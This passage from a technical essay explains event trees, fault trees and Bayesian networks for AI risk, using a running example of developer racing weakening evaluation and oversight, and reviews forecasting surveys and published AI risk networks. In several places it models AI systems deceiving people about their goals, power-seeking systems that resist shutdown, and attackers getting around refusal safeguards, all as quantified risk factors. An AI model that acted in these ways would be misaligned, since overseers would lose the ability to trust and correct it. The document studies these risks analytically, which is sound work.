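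The rapid scenario covers capabilities but not deployment, so the fairest comparison is with the first four steps of the 2043 forecast, whose probabilities multiply to 2.3 per cent. The scenario is less demanding, because it requires most tasks instead of nearly all, and respondents only had to judge which of three descriptions would fit best. Still, the economists' figure is six times as high for a date 12 years earlier, and the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

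### Forecasts on both sides of a branch

Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario, so their survey works like an event tree with three conditioning branches. The economists' median forecast for annual US growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5 per cent overall and 3.3 per cent under rapid progress. The researchers checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to one and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the overall forecast. They invited people to revise inconsistent forecasts.

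Separate branches let the researchers examine why experts disagreed about the long-run economy. They found that the disagreement came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less from how fast experts thought it would arrive. A single growth forecast from each expert could not have separated these two sources.

A pilot survey by the evaluation organisation METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used a conditioning branch for a similar purpose. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters,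 so most of the disagreement seemed to be about whether AI would reach that level. The groups still disagreed about whether a threefold acceleration would lead to extreme events, such as disasters on the scale of COVID. The samples were small, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

The institute had earlier built larger trees for extinction risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters helped identify the most informative ones. A question scored well if its answer was uncertain and would change the forecast considerably.

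Seven superforecasters then considered every combination of answers to four questions, which made 16 scenarios:

- Will AI systems stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030?
- Will experts judge by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible and will soon be cheap and practical to make?
- Will AI unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, without an effective global response?
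- Will developers have to shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it seeks power?

Each forecaster estimated the probability of every scenario and of extinction within it. The scenario probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent, and the form showed the overall risk implied by these estimates, using the law of total probability. The average overall risk was 0.94 per cent, rising to 6.21 per cent if the answers to the questions about pathogens and deaths were both yes. The forecasters gave that combination a probability of 2.82 per cent, but it contributed 0.175 percentage points (0.0282 × 0.0621), nearly a fifth of the total risk. The risk was 10.7 times the average if all four answers were yes and 0.3 times the average if all were no.

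These figures depend heavily on a few people. One forecaster's overall estimate of 4.2 per cent contributes about two-thirds of the 0.94 per cent average. The questions are indicators, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require them to be causes. For example, the shutdown of a power-seeking system might raise the forecast because it reveals an existing danger, which preventing the shutdown would not remove.

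Another question described conditions close to an AI race. It asked whether, by 2030, either the United States and China would both be spending heavily on AI, with little research collaboration and similar economic strength, or private investment would be very high with no dominant company. Assuming the answer was yes barely changed the forecasts. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was 1.0 times their overall estimate, and the experts' was 1.1 times theirs.

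This seems to conflict with the view that racing is a major source of risk, but the comparison understates any effect because the overall risk already includes the chance of racing. In the running example, racing makes harm twenty times as likely, yet the ratio of the risk under racing to the overall risk is only 0.02 / 0.0086 = 2.3. The experts gave the arms race a 38 per cent chance, so a ratio of 1.1 would mean that the risk is about 17 per cent higher with it than without it. That increase is still small, but it is weak evidence about racing in general because only four experts answered the question, which combines two quite different situations.

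The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues gave the full set of combinations only to the superforecasters. A fifth yes-or-no question would have doubled the number of scenarios to 32. The public version, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), pairs the extinction question with each of four indicators separately. This is much easier for forecasters, but it does not show how the risk changes when several of the events happen together.

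Using a few broad scenarios, as Karger and colleagues did, keeps the number of branches down, but the scenarios have to cover every possibility. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that a similar question offered slow, moderate and rapid progress but no "none of these" option. Karger and colleagues technically avoided this problem by asking for the closest match, because some scenario is always closest. But the slow branch then includes both the progress it describes and a world in which AI hardly improves, and an economic forecast for that branch may be about either.

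## Parent nodes in Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network for the running example, racing (R) is a parent node of the evaluation (E) and oversight (O) because it weakens both. The network gives the same probability of harm as the event tree, but the analyst can also use it to reason from effects to causes, for example to find how likely racing is after an evaluation has missed a flaw.

### The factorisation rule

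The network for the running example has five nodes. R has arrows into E and O, and harm (H) has arrows coming in from E, O and the flawed model (M):

> E ← R → O

> M, E, O → H

Each node has one table:

| Node | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| R: developers are racing | None | 0.4 |
| M: the model has a dangerous flaw | None | 0.1 |
| E: evaluation would miss the flaw | R | 0.5 under racing, 0.1 without |
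| O: oversight would fail | R | 0.4 under racing, 0.1 without |
| H: harm | M, E, O | 1 if all three are true, otherwise 0 |

Straub and Der Kiureghian (2010), in *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods*, state the factorisation rule in general form: the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Here that means

P(R, M, E, O, H) = P(R) × P(M) × P(E | R) × P(O | R) × P(H | M, E, O)

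For example, in one state developers are racing, the model is flawed, the evaluation misses the flaw, and oversight catches it in time. The probability of this state is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.012, the same as for that path in the event tree. The probabilities of the two states that end in harm also match those in the event tree, so their total is again 0.0086.

Five two-valued variables have 32 combinations of values. An analyst who listed their probabilities directly would need 31 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1. The network needs only six, plus the zeros and ones in the table for harm.

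The saving depends on the assumption that, once the values of a variable's parents are known, the variable is independent of everything except its own descendants (Poole 1993, *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*). A missing arrow is therefore a claim about how variables are related. The network above has no arrow from R to M, which means that racing does not make flawed models more common. This is a deliberate simplification, which an analyst could remove by drawing the arrow and giving M a second probability.

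### Translating a fault tree

Any fault tree can become a Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) give a procedure with four steps:

1. Turn each basic event into a root node, which has no parents, and give it the event's probability.
2. If the same basic event appears in several places in the tree, create only one node for it.
3. Turn each gate, together with the event it produces, into a node whose parents are the gate's inputs.
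4. Fill in the gate's table with zeros and ones. For an AND gate, the output has probability 1 if every parent is true and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, it has probability 1 if at least one parent is true.

In the plant with two diesel generators and a battery, "all onsite DC power fails" becomes a node with three parents. Its table has eight rows, with a 1 in the row where all three parents have failed and a 0 in the other seven. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses a similar translation, in which each gate becomes an equation that computes its output from its inputs.

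The procedure turns the fault tree that includes racing as an uncertain event, with two versions of each safeguard, into a network with 13 nodes, six for the basic events and seven for the gates (treating each NOT as part of the gate it feeds). The network at the start of this section has five. The other eight are the four versions of the safeguards and the four AND gates that select them. The tables for E and O make these eight unnecessary. For instance, E-under-racing is the row of E's table for racing.

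### Uncertain gates and conditions with several levels

Once a fault tree gate is converted to a conditional probability table, the table's entries no longer have to be 0 or 1. Portinale and Bobbio analyse an industrial controller that normally fails if both its power supplies fail. They then imagine a spare supply, shared with other systems, that is available 30 per cent of the time. If both main supplies fail, the controller now fails with probability 0.7, so they change the 1 in the table to 0.7.

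If only eight in ten flaws that get past both safeguards lead to harm in the running example, the 1 in the table for H becomes 0.8 and the probability of harm falls to 0.00688. A fault tree could also represent this, with an inhibit gate and a fraction. Irregular tables are harder to express with gates. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) describes a system of three components that works with probability 0.9 when all three work. The probability is 0.4 if only the first component has failed, 0.3 if only the second has, and 0.5 if only the third has.

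Portinale and Bobbio point out that minimal cut sets no longer make sense when gates are uncertain, because no combination of failures is guaranteed to cause the top event. They suggest ranking complete states of the system by probability instead. This is less convenient for someone who wants a short list of the ways a system can fail.

A node can also have more than two values. In a fault tree, where events are either true or false, the analyst needs a separate event for each level of a condition and some way to stop two levels from holding at once. In a network, racing can simply be absent, moderate or intense. Suppose the 0.4 for racing divides equally between the last two:

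| Racing | Probability | Evaluation would miss the flaw | Oversight would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Intense | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The averages under racing are still 0.5 and 0.4, as in the original example. But the probability of harm is now

0.1 × (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.0102

This is 19 per cent higher than 0.0086. The two-valued version put all racing into one category, which hid a common cause, since both safeguards are weakest when the race is intense.

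A parent node can have parents of its own. If weak regulation makes racing more likely, the analyst adds a node for regulation with an arrow into R. Suppose the probability of weak regulation is 0.5, and the probability of racing is 0.6 under weak regulation and 0.2 under strong regulation. The overall probability of racing is still 0.4, and the tables for E and O don't change.

### Updating on evidence

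When the analyst learns the value of one node, the network revises the probabilities of the others using Bayes' theorem. A missed flaw raises the probability of racing from 0.40 to 0.77, as before. Oversight now looks less reliable as well:

P(O | E) = 0.77 × 0.4 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.33

The network can answer many such questions without any change to its tables:

| What the analyst learns | Probability of racing | Probability that oversight would fail |
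|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| The evaluation would catch a flaw | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| The evaluation missed a flaw | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| The evaluation missed a flaw, but oversight worked | 0.69 | 0 |
| The release caused harm | 0.93 | 1 |
| The release caused no harm | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The evidence in the second row could come from a test in which someone plants a flaw and the evaluators find it. The last row shows that a release without harm barely changes the probability of racing, because most releases cause no harm whether or not developers are racing. A missed flaw is far more informative, and a developer can look for one without waiting for an accident.

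None of the fault tree devices gives these results directly, because fault tree software normally reports the probability of the top event, and the analyst has to apply Bayes' theorem separately.

Portinale and Bobbio show how updating a network's probabilities can help diagnose a failure. Their controller has three parallel channels, each with an input unit, a processor and an output unit. After 400,000 hours of operation, the probability of having failed is 0.106 for an input unit and 0.093 for an output unit. Given that the whole controller has failed, these probabilities rise to 0.172 and 0.204, making the output unit the more likely of the two to have failed. The input side has more backup, so a fault there is less likely to explain the controller's failure. Investigators of an AI incident could use a network in the same way to decide which conditions to examine first.

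Updated probabilities can be sensitive to small errors in the tables, though. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes a network of about 30 nodes that he built with a plant pathologist to diagnose root damage in apple trees. Based on weather records, the probability of cold damage in the region was 0.95, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist estimated the probability of no reports if there had been damage at 0.025, which reduced the probability of damage to 0.33. An estimate of 0.1 would have reduced it only to 0.67.

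Henrion found this sensitivity where two pieces of evidence conflict, but a milder version affects the running example. The 0.77 probability of racing after a missed flaw depends on the evaluation's failure rate without racing, which is 0.1. At a rate of 0.05, the probability would be 0.87, and at 0.2 it would be 0.63. An analyst who reports an updated probability should therefore also report how it changes with the less certain entries.

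### Why the safeguards become independent once racing is known

A missed flaw makes oversight look worse only because it makes racing more likely, so it adds nothing once the analyst knows whether developers are racing. This follows from the factorisation rule, since with R fixed

P(E and O | R) = P(E | R) × P(O | R)

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) states the general rule that when two variables share a parent and have no other connection, conditioning on the parent makes them independent. The opposite happens when two variables share a child. M and E, the parents of H, start out independent but become dependent once the analyst knows that no harm occurred. If the analyst then learns that both safeguards failed, the model cannot have had a dangerous flaw.

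The graph encodes the assumption that E and O are independent given R, which may be false. The evaluation and oversight may rely on the same monitoring tool, or the same understaffed team may run both. Learning that the evaluation missed a flaw would then raise the probability that oversight fails, even if we already knew the state of the race.

Henrion's expert ran into this problem when he first drew cold weather as the parent of both cold damage in the orchard and reports of damage in the region. On reflection, he judged that he would learn something about the orchard from the reports even if he knew the weather. The missing variable was whether trees in the region had actually suffered damage, and adding it as a node restored the independence. Henrion concludes that such failures of independence are useful because they point to a hidden variable.

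The same question could help an analyst of AI risk: if someone already knew whether developers were racing, would a missed flaw still change their view of oversight? Asking this only checks the network's structure against expert opinion. Touzet and colleagues caution that the arrows are a strong assumption that can be hard to validate fully.

### How the tables grow

A node with k two-valued parents needs a table with 2^k rows, so ten conditions require 1,024 rows. Straub and Der Kiureghian give the example of a node with 20 parents. A program that calculates with the node and all its parents at once has to handle 2^21 entries, or about two million.

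The number of parent combinations grows faster when each parent has more levels. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes a node whose three parents have five levels each, so the analyst has to ask an expert 5³ = 125 questions. The expert's answers are mostly consistent when given close together, but answers given far apart are almost impossible to keep consistent.

Even a large dataset can leave much of a probability table empty. Anand and Downs, in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*, trained a network on the medical records of 11,000 children. Most rows of the table for asthma had no matching cases, so the software filled them with a default probability of 50 per cent, although only about 19 per cent of the children had asthma. AI risk analysts have far fewer cases.

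The number of probabilities each node needs depends on how many arrows point into it, not on the number of conditions in the whole model. If there are three conditions and three steps, and each condition affects only one step, the network needs three probabilities for the conditions and six for the steps. A full event tree for the same model has 64 paths, although many of its probabilities repeat.

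An intermediate node can also reduce the work. Henrion's expert judged that waterlogged soil and winter cold had the same effects on a tree, so they combined the two into one node for stress. This cut each of the four tables that depended on them to a third of its size. In an AI risk model, an analyst could draw arrows from racing, investor pressure and a fixed launch date into a node for "time available for testing", and only that node would need an arrow into the evaluation.

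### The noisy-OR shortcut

If several conditions can each cause a failure separately, the analyst can calculate the table from a few numbers. The usual method is the noisy-OR, which Henrion credits to Pearl. It works like an OR gate with unreliable inputs. Each condition that is present has its own chance of causing the failure, and *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013) describes an "inhibitor" on each input that may block the effect. The failure is avoided only if every condition that is present is blocked:

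P(failure) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Here b is the background probability of failure when none of the conditions is present, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the conditions that are present. The fault tree with an OR gate and an inhibit gate for the evaluation was a noisy-OR with one condition, racing. Its background probability was 0.1 and the strength of racing was 0.44, which together give a failure probability of 0.5 when racing is present.

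To extend the example, take those two figures to apply when regulation is strong and there are enough skilled testers. Give weak regulation a strength of 0.2 and a shortage of testers a strength of 0.3. If all three conditions are present, the evaluation catches a flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, so it misses one with probability 0.72. The same formula fills in the whole table:

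| Conditions present | Probability that the evaluation misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Weak regulation | 0.28 |
| Shortage of testers | 0.37 |
| Weak regulation and shortage | 0.50 |
| Racing | 0.50 |
| Racing and weak regulation | 0.60 |
| Racing and shortage | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.72 |

The analyst had to estimate four numbers instead of eight. With ten conditions, it would be 11 instead of 1,024.

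Henrion compared the shortcut with full tables that his expert had supplied. In one case, the probability of late growth was 0.6 with a warm autumn alone and 0.8 with late pruning alone. The expert put the probability with both at 0.9, and the formula gives 0.91. In another, a version of the noisy-OR for conditions with several levels needed five numbers instead of 18, and its largest error was 0.15. These results are encouraging, but they come from one expert on one subject, and an error of 0.15 would matter a great deal for a safeguard meant to fail rarely.

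### Racing combined with weak regulation

The noisy-OR assumes that causes act separately. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) describes this as one cause having the same impact whichever others are already present. In the table above, racing removes about 44 per cent of the evaluation's remaining ability to catch flaws, however strict the regulation is.

There is good reason to doubt this, because racing and weak regulation may reinforce each other. If the law requires a minimum period of testing, a developer in a race can't cut it short, so racing does less damage. Weak regulation may also do little harm without a race, because developers have less reason to hurry.

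To see how much this could matter, suppose the running example's failure rates for the evaluation are averages over strong and weak regulation, which are equally likely whether or not there is racing:

| Regulation | Miss probability under racing | Miss probability without racing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An analyst using a noisy-OR would estimate the three cases in which at most one condition is present, and calculate the fourth:

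1 − 0.7 × 0.88 / 0.92 = 0.33

This is less than half the correct figure of 0.7. If oversight depends only on racing, as before, the overall probability of harm is 0.0056 instead of 0.0086. The noisy-OR also makes regulation appear to hardly matter during a race, since the miss probability is 0.30 with strong regulation and 0.33 with weak regulation. The figures are invented, but any strong reinforcement would produce an error in this direction.

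With two conditions, the remedy is to fill in all four rows. In a larger table, the analyst can directly estimate the combinations where they suspect an interaction and calculate the rest. Anand and Downs tested a rule of this kind, the recursive noisy-OR, which applies a known interaction to larger combinations. In the three-condition example, suppose an expert says that racing and weak regulation together make the evaluation miss 80 per cent of flaws instead of 60. That halves its chance of catching a flaw, from 0.4 to 0.2. The rule then halves the chance when testers are also scarce, from 0.28 to 0.14.

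Anand and Downs measured how well each version of their network ranked children by their risk of asthma, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of test cases, the network trained on data scored 0.726, the recursive rule 0.724 and the ordinary noisy-OR 0.697. The pattern was similar on a second set, and the differences were not statistically significant. The ordinary noisy-OR therefore ranked the children almost as well as the other two versions. This is only weak evidence that it is accurate enough for risk analysis, where the probabilities themselves matter and the worst combinations may account for most of the risk.

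The shortcut also fails when one cause weakens another. In Poole's example, tampering alone sets off a fire alarm with probability 0.85, but if there is a fire, tampering lowers the probability of an alarm from 0.99 to 0.5. No noisy-OR can represent this, because adding a cause never lowers the probability it gives. Anand and Downs found some combinations of this kind in their data. The recursive rule can give impossible probabilities for them, so they used the ordinary noisy-OR in those rows.

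### What the other models can reproduce

A fault tree can, strictly speaking, represent a power supply whose failure may damage a processor, although Portinale and Bobbio write that it cannot. The analyst adds an event for "the surge damages the processor", gives it a probability and joins it to the surge with an AND gate.

Poole proves more generally that any Bayesian network whose variables have a finite number of values can be rewritten as logical rules plus independent uncertain events, with a separate event for each row of each table. In the running example, these events are E-under-racing, E-without-racing and their counterparts for oversight, so the fault tree with paired versions is an instance of Poole's construction. He warns that the number of extra events can grow exponentially. A safeguard with ten two-valued conditions would need 1,024 versions, one for each row of its table.

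A fault tree with enough extra events therefore gives the same joint probabilities as the network without needing more estimates. But its diagram is much larger, and the software that evaluates it must handle the NOT terms correctly.

Event trees can also represent Bayesian networks with categorical variables. *Staged Trees and Asymmetry-Labeled DAGs* (Varando, Carli and Leonelli, 2021) treats these networks as a special case of staged trees, which are event trees that mark where different branches share the same probabilities. Trees can be updated on evidence by removing the paths that conflict with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, as in *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020). In the running example's event tree, this again gives a probability of 0.77 for racing given a missed flaw.

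A Bayesian network is more compact than a full event tree and easier to query. With 20 two-valued variables and at most two parents for each, the network needs no more than 80 probabilities, whereas the event tree has over a million paths. The analyst can ask about any variable given any others without redrawing the model or deciding in advance which question comes first.

But Genewein and colleagues also note that trees can represent dependencies that hold only in some branches, and dependencies whose direction differs between branches. For example, without a race, developers might use evaluation results to plan their oversight, while in a race they might release the model first and use early signs of trouble to decide what to evaluate. An event tree can put evaluation and oversight in a different order in each branch, but an ordinary Bayesian network with one node for each has the same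 arrow between them in every case.

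## Published AI Bayesian networks and the conditions they include

A Bayesian network can include any background condition as a parent node if the analyst adds it. In the most detailed published networks of AI risk, the main condition is the AI's capability. Some networks include defences. Racing and regulation appear mostly in networks based on written arguments, whose probabilities are the least reliable.

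### SaferAI's cyberattack models

In December 2025, SaferAI and researchers from several other organisations published nine networks for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each covers one kind of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs who send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, to governments that steal secrets. Every network calculates expected damage in the same way:

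damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is itself the product of its steps' chances of success, because the team assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. The team chose the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimated each step's chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded.

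The root nodes are scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities to find, exploit or repair. Each root node's value is the hardest task the AI can complete in a single attempt. Each estimated quantity in the network, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a step succeeds, depends on one of the two scores. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, so the scores are only a rough guide for phishing.

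The team calculated the damage at three levels of AI capability: AI that gives attackers no real help, the best AI available in October 2025, and AI that can solve every benchmark task. In seven of the nine models, the damage was greater with the October 2025 AI than without useful AI. Damage from phishing by amateurs increased the most. AI that can solve every task raised the damage further. None of the four factors in the formula was the main cause of the increase in every model.

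In the other two models, on government espionage and on ransomware attacks against large companies, estimated damage fell when attackers used the October 2025 systems. The estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, which predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall is probably an artefact. The team recommends against basing decisions on the exact figures. The results are also out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since then.

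### AI capability as the common cause

In these networks, the benchmark scores are a shared background condition, like racing in the running example. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so a more capable AI makes several steps of an attack easier. Because the steps depend on the scores, the networks capture at least part of this effect.

Neither racing between developers nor regulation is a node. Both could affect the damage, for instance by changing how soon more capable systems become available, so the analyst has to account for them when choosing the benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues, who describe the general method, intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for more diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, and some effects of racing may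 be of that kind.

Racing would be fairly easy to add if it affected attacks only through AI capability. The analyst could draw an arrow from racing to each benchmark node and state how likely each score is with and without racing. The experts' existing estimates would still be valid, because they are already conditional on the score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two capability levels, with expected damage of $100 million a year at the lower one and $300 million at the higher one. The probability of reaching the higher level is 0.6 with racing and 0.3 without. Then

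damage with racing = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 300 = $220 million

damage without racing = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 300 = $160 million

If racing has a probability of 0.4, the overall figure is $184 million. The analyst needed only three new probabilities. But racing could also lead developers to release models with weaker protections against misuse, and that effect would need its own arrow.

The networks are less flexible than the one for the running example. The team notes that each step's estimate assumes the previous step succeeded, so the networks cannot be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another has. An investigator who knew that an attack had failed could not use them to work out which step had probably failed.

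### Defences outside the network

SaferAI treats the strength of a victim's defences as part of the choice of target. Two of its models cover the same kind of ransomware attack, one against small companies and one against large ones, and another two cover sabotage of small and large infrastructure. Since larger targets may have better defences, each pair resembles a fault tree solved twice, with a house event set to true in one run and false in the other. The comparison is imperfect because size also affects other things, such as the damage from a successful attack.

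The team left out new defences that people might adopt against AI-assisted attacks because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That expectation is plausible in the short term, but the omission means the models cannot show how much a particular defensive measure would help unless experts revise the estimates.

The team assumes unrestricted access to AI, so it also leaves out developers' own safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. It does this because some attackers have got around these safeguards even in leading models. It suggests that a later version could include the probability of gaining unrestricted access as a multiplier.

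An analyst who adds this factor has to be careful about what it multiplies. Suppose attackers would cause $100 million of damage without AI and $180 million with it, and the probability of access is 0.5. Access affects only the additional $80 million, so the expected damage is

100 + 0.5 × 80 = $140 million

Multiplying the whole $180 million by 0.5 would give $90 million, which is less than the damage without any AI. This repeats the inhibit gate's error of treating access to AI as necessary for harm that attackers could also cause without it.

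### Defences as nodes

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks that include defences from the start. They want to improve the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks. These thresholds mark the point at which a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. Many depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and a model either crosses them or does not. A network could instead give the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

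One example network models phishing. It has nodes for attackers' advantages, such as an AI's command of language, and for defences, such as email filtering. Its final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. Other possible nodes include how well staff training works, how often AI models refuse to help, and whether organisations can afford a defence and apply it properly.

Some of the evidence they collect suggests why defences need their own nodes. In one experiment, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in phishing messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages without any false alarms. If that detection rate applied to the AI-written messages, only about 1.5 per cent of them would both get past the filter and receive a click (0.0275 × 0.54). But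 if only 30 per cent of organisations used such a filter, the overall figure would be

0.3 × 0.015 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.38

This rough calculation assumes that a message's ability to fool people is unrelated to its ability to fool the filter. Even so, it suggests that how widely a defence is used can matter as much as how well it works. A network with a single node for "phishing succeeds" would not show these two factors separately.

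Jackson and colleagues built small trial networks but did not calculate a risk figure. They found that published reports contain plenty of information, but that extracting and combining it takes a lot of work. They also say there is no standard method for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities. The variables they list for phishing do not include regulation or racing between developers. They recommend checking, among other things, whether a finished network leaves out key variables, and that check would be a good time to consider both.

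Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulation usually requires historical data. This overstates the difference, since SaferAI's team ran Monte Carlo simulations on its Bayesian networks and used experts' ranges where data was missing. A network shows which probabilities the analyst needs, but the analyst still has to obtain them, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data for a complex network.

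### Networks from written arguments

People who write about catastrophic AI risk often discuss competition and politics at length, so a network based on their arguments is more likely to include these conditions. The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risk) built such models by hand, which is slow. Meyer's thesis *AMTAIR* (2025) describes software that automates the work with language models. The software first identifies the claims in a text and which ones influence which others. It then generates a question for every probability the network needs. A language model answers these questions, using the author's figures where they exist and inferring the rest.

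Meyer applied the software to Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which Carlsmith had presented as a single path with six premises. The resulting network has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and it needed answers to more than 100 questions. One node is the decision to deploy an AI system that may be misaligned. Its parents are the incentives to build such systems and whether the AI deceives people about its goals:

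| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | No | 0.75 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | No | 0.30 |

Incentives are a background condition in this network. Strong incentives raise the probability of deployment by 45 percentage points without deception and by 30 points with it. Incentives are broader than racing, since a company without competitors might still want a very useful system. Carlsmith gave only one probability for each premise, so most of the hundred or so answers must have come from the language model's inferences and not from his stated figures.

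Some of the numbers do not fit together. In an excerpt from the network, the probability that humanity is disempowered is 0.208, and the probability of existential catastrophe given disempowerment is 0.95. Catastrophe is impossible without disempowerment. The law of total probability therefore gives

P(catastrophe) = 0.208 × 0.95 = 0.198

But the same excerpt gives the overall probability of catastrophe as 0.05, which is Carlsmith's estimate. The 0.208 figure is the product of his first three premises (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4), so the language model seems to have taken it from too early in the argument. The probability of disempowerment would have to be about 0.053 for the figures to agree.

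A smaller error of this type appears in the thesis's test case, a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The results list a probability of 0.322 for wet grass and 0.448 for the sprinkler being on. Recalculating from the conditional probabilities gives 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.45 for the grass, so the two figures appear to be swapped. In both cases, each node's probabilities still add up to 1, so checking that sum is not enough. The software also needs to compare each node's overall probability with the one its table implies.

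### Regulation and arms races in AMTAIR

Meyer uses the Carlsmith network to illustrate a policy requiring safety certification before deployment. The policy lowers the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of existential catastrophe falls from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Scaling the risk in proportion to the probability of deployment would give a similar result, between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent.

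This example represents regulation as a change to one probability rather than as a node, so, like a change set in SAPHIRE, it does not appear in the diagram. The example also leaves out any interaction between regulation and incentives. If certification were a third parent of the deployment decision, the analyst could make it less effective when incentives are strong, because strong incentives give companies more reason to evade the rules or press for exemptions. *AMTAIR* also describes policies that would add nodes, such as mandatory review boards, but gives no worked example.

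Background conditions are more prominent in a network from a second text, a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how existing and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. It includes four ways in which AI could make other dangers worse:

- relations between states, including arms races
- the concentration of corporate power
- stable repressive regimes
- poorer political decision-making

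These conditions influence dangers such as nuclear conflict, biological risks and misaligned AI. An arms race between states differs somewhat from racing between companies, but both can raise the probability of several harms without being a step towards any of them.

Two people with experience in formal logic each built this network by hand so that Meyer could compare their versions. They agreed almost completely on the nodes and arrows but differed by up to 30 percentage points on the probabilities, partly because of the original paper's wording. For example, Meyer suggests that a reasonable reader could take the statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

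A difference of 30 percentage points can nearly double the estimated probability of harm, even when two readers draw the same network. In the running example, if one reader puts the evaluation's failure rate under racing at 0.35 and another puts it at 0.65, with the other numbers unchanged, the probability of harm is 0.0062 for the first reader and 0.011 for the second.

The software has no measured accuracy rate. The thesis gives 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on structure as the level at which the software would be useful, and leaves comprehensive testing to future work. Each person took four to six hours to process the paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, while the software took less than two minutes. For now, the software is probably best used to draft a diagram of the conditions an author considers important, with people checking the arrows and getting the probabilities from elsewhere.

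### Asking experts for the numbers

For most AI risks, the estimates come from experts. SaferAI's team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave revised estimates.

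The model has ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates per expert in each round. Each estimate consists of four numbers, for a total of 200, or 400 with a two-valued background condition that affects every quantity. The team reduced the work by not asking about steps that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success without AI. An analyst adding racing could similarly ask only about the steps that racing is likely to change.

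Even careful experts make mistakes in a task this long. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The team also tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, where 1 means that distance and width match perfectly.

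When the team combined the answers, it preserved some of the dependence between them. Each run of the simulation chose one expert at random and used that person's estimates throughout. By contrast, the bowtie model of loss of control drew every input independently. A small example shows the difference. Suppose one expert thinks that evaluation fails with probability 0.5 and oversight with probability 0.4, while another says 0.1 for both. Using one expert at a time, the average probability that both safeguards fail is

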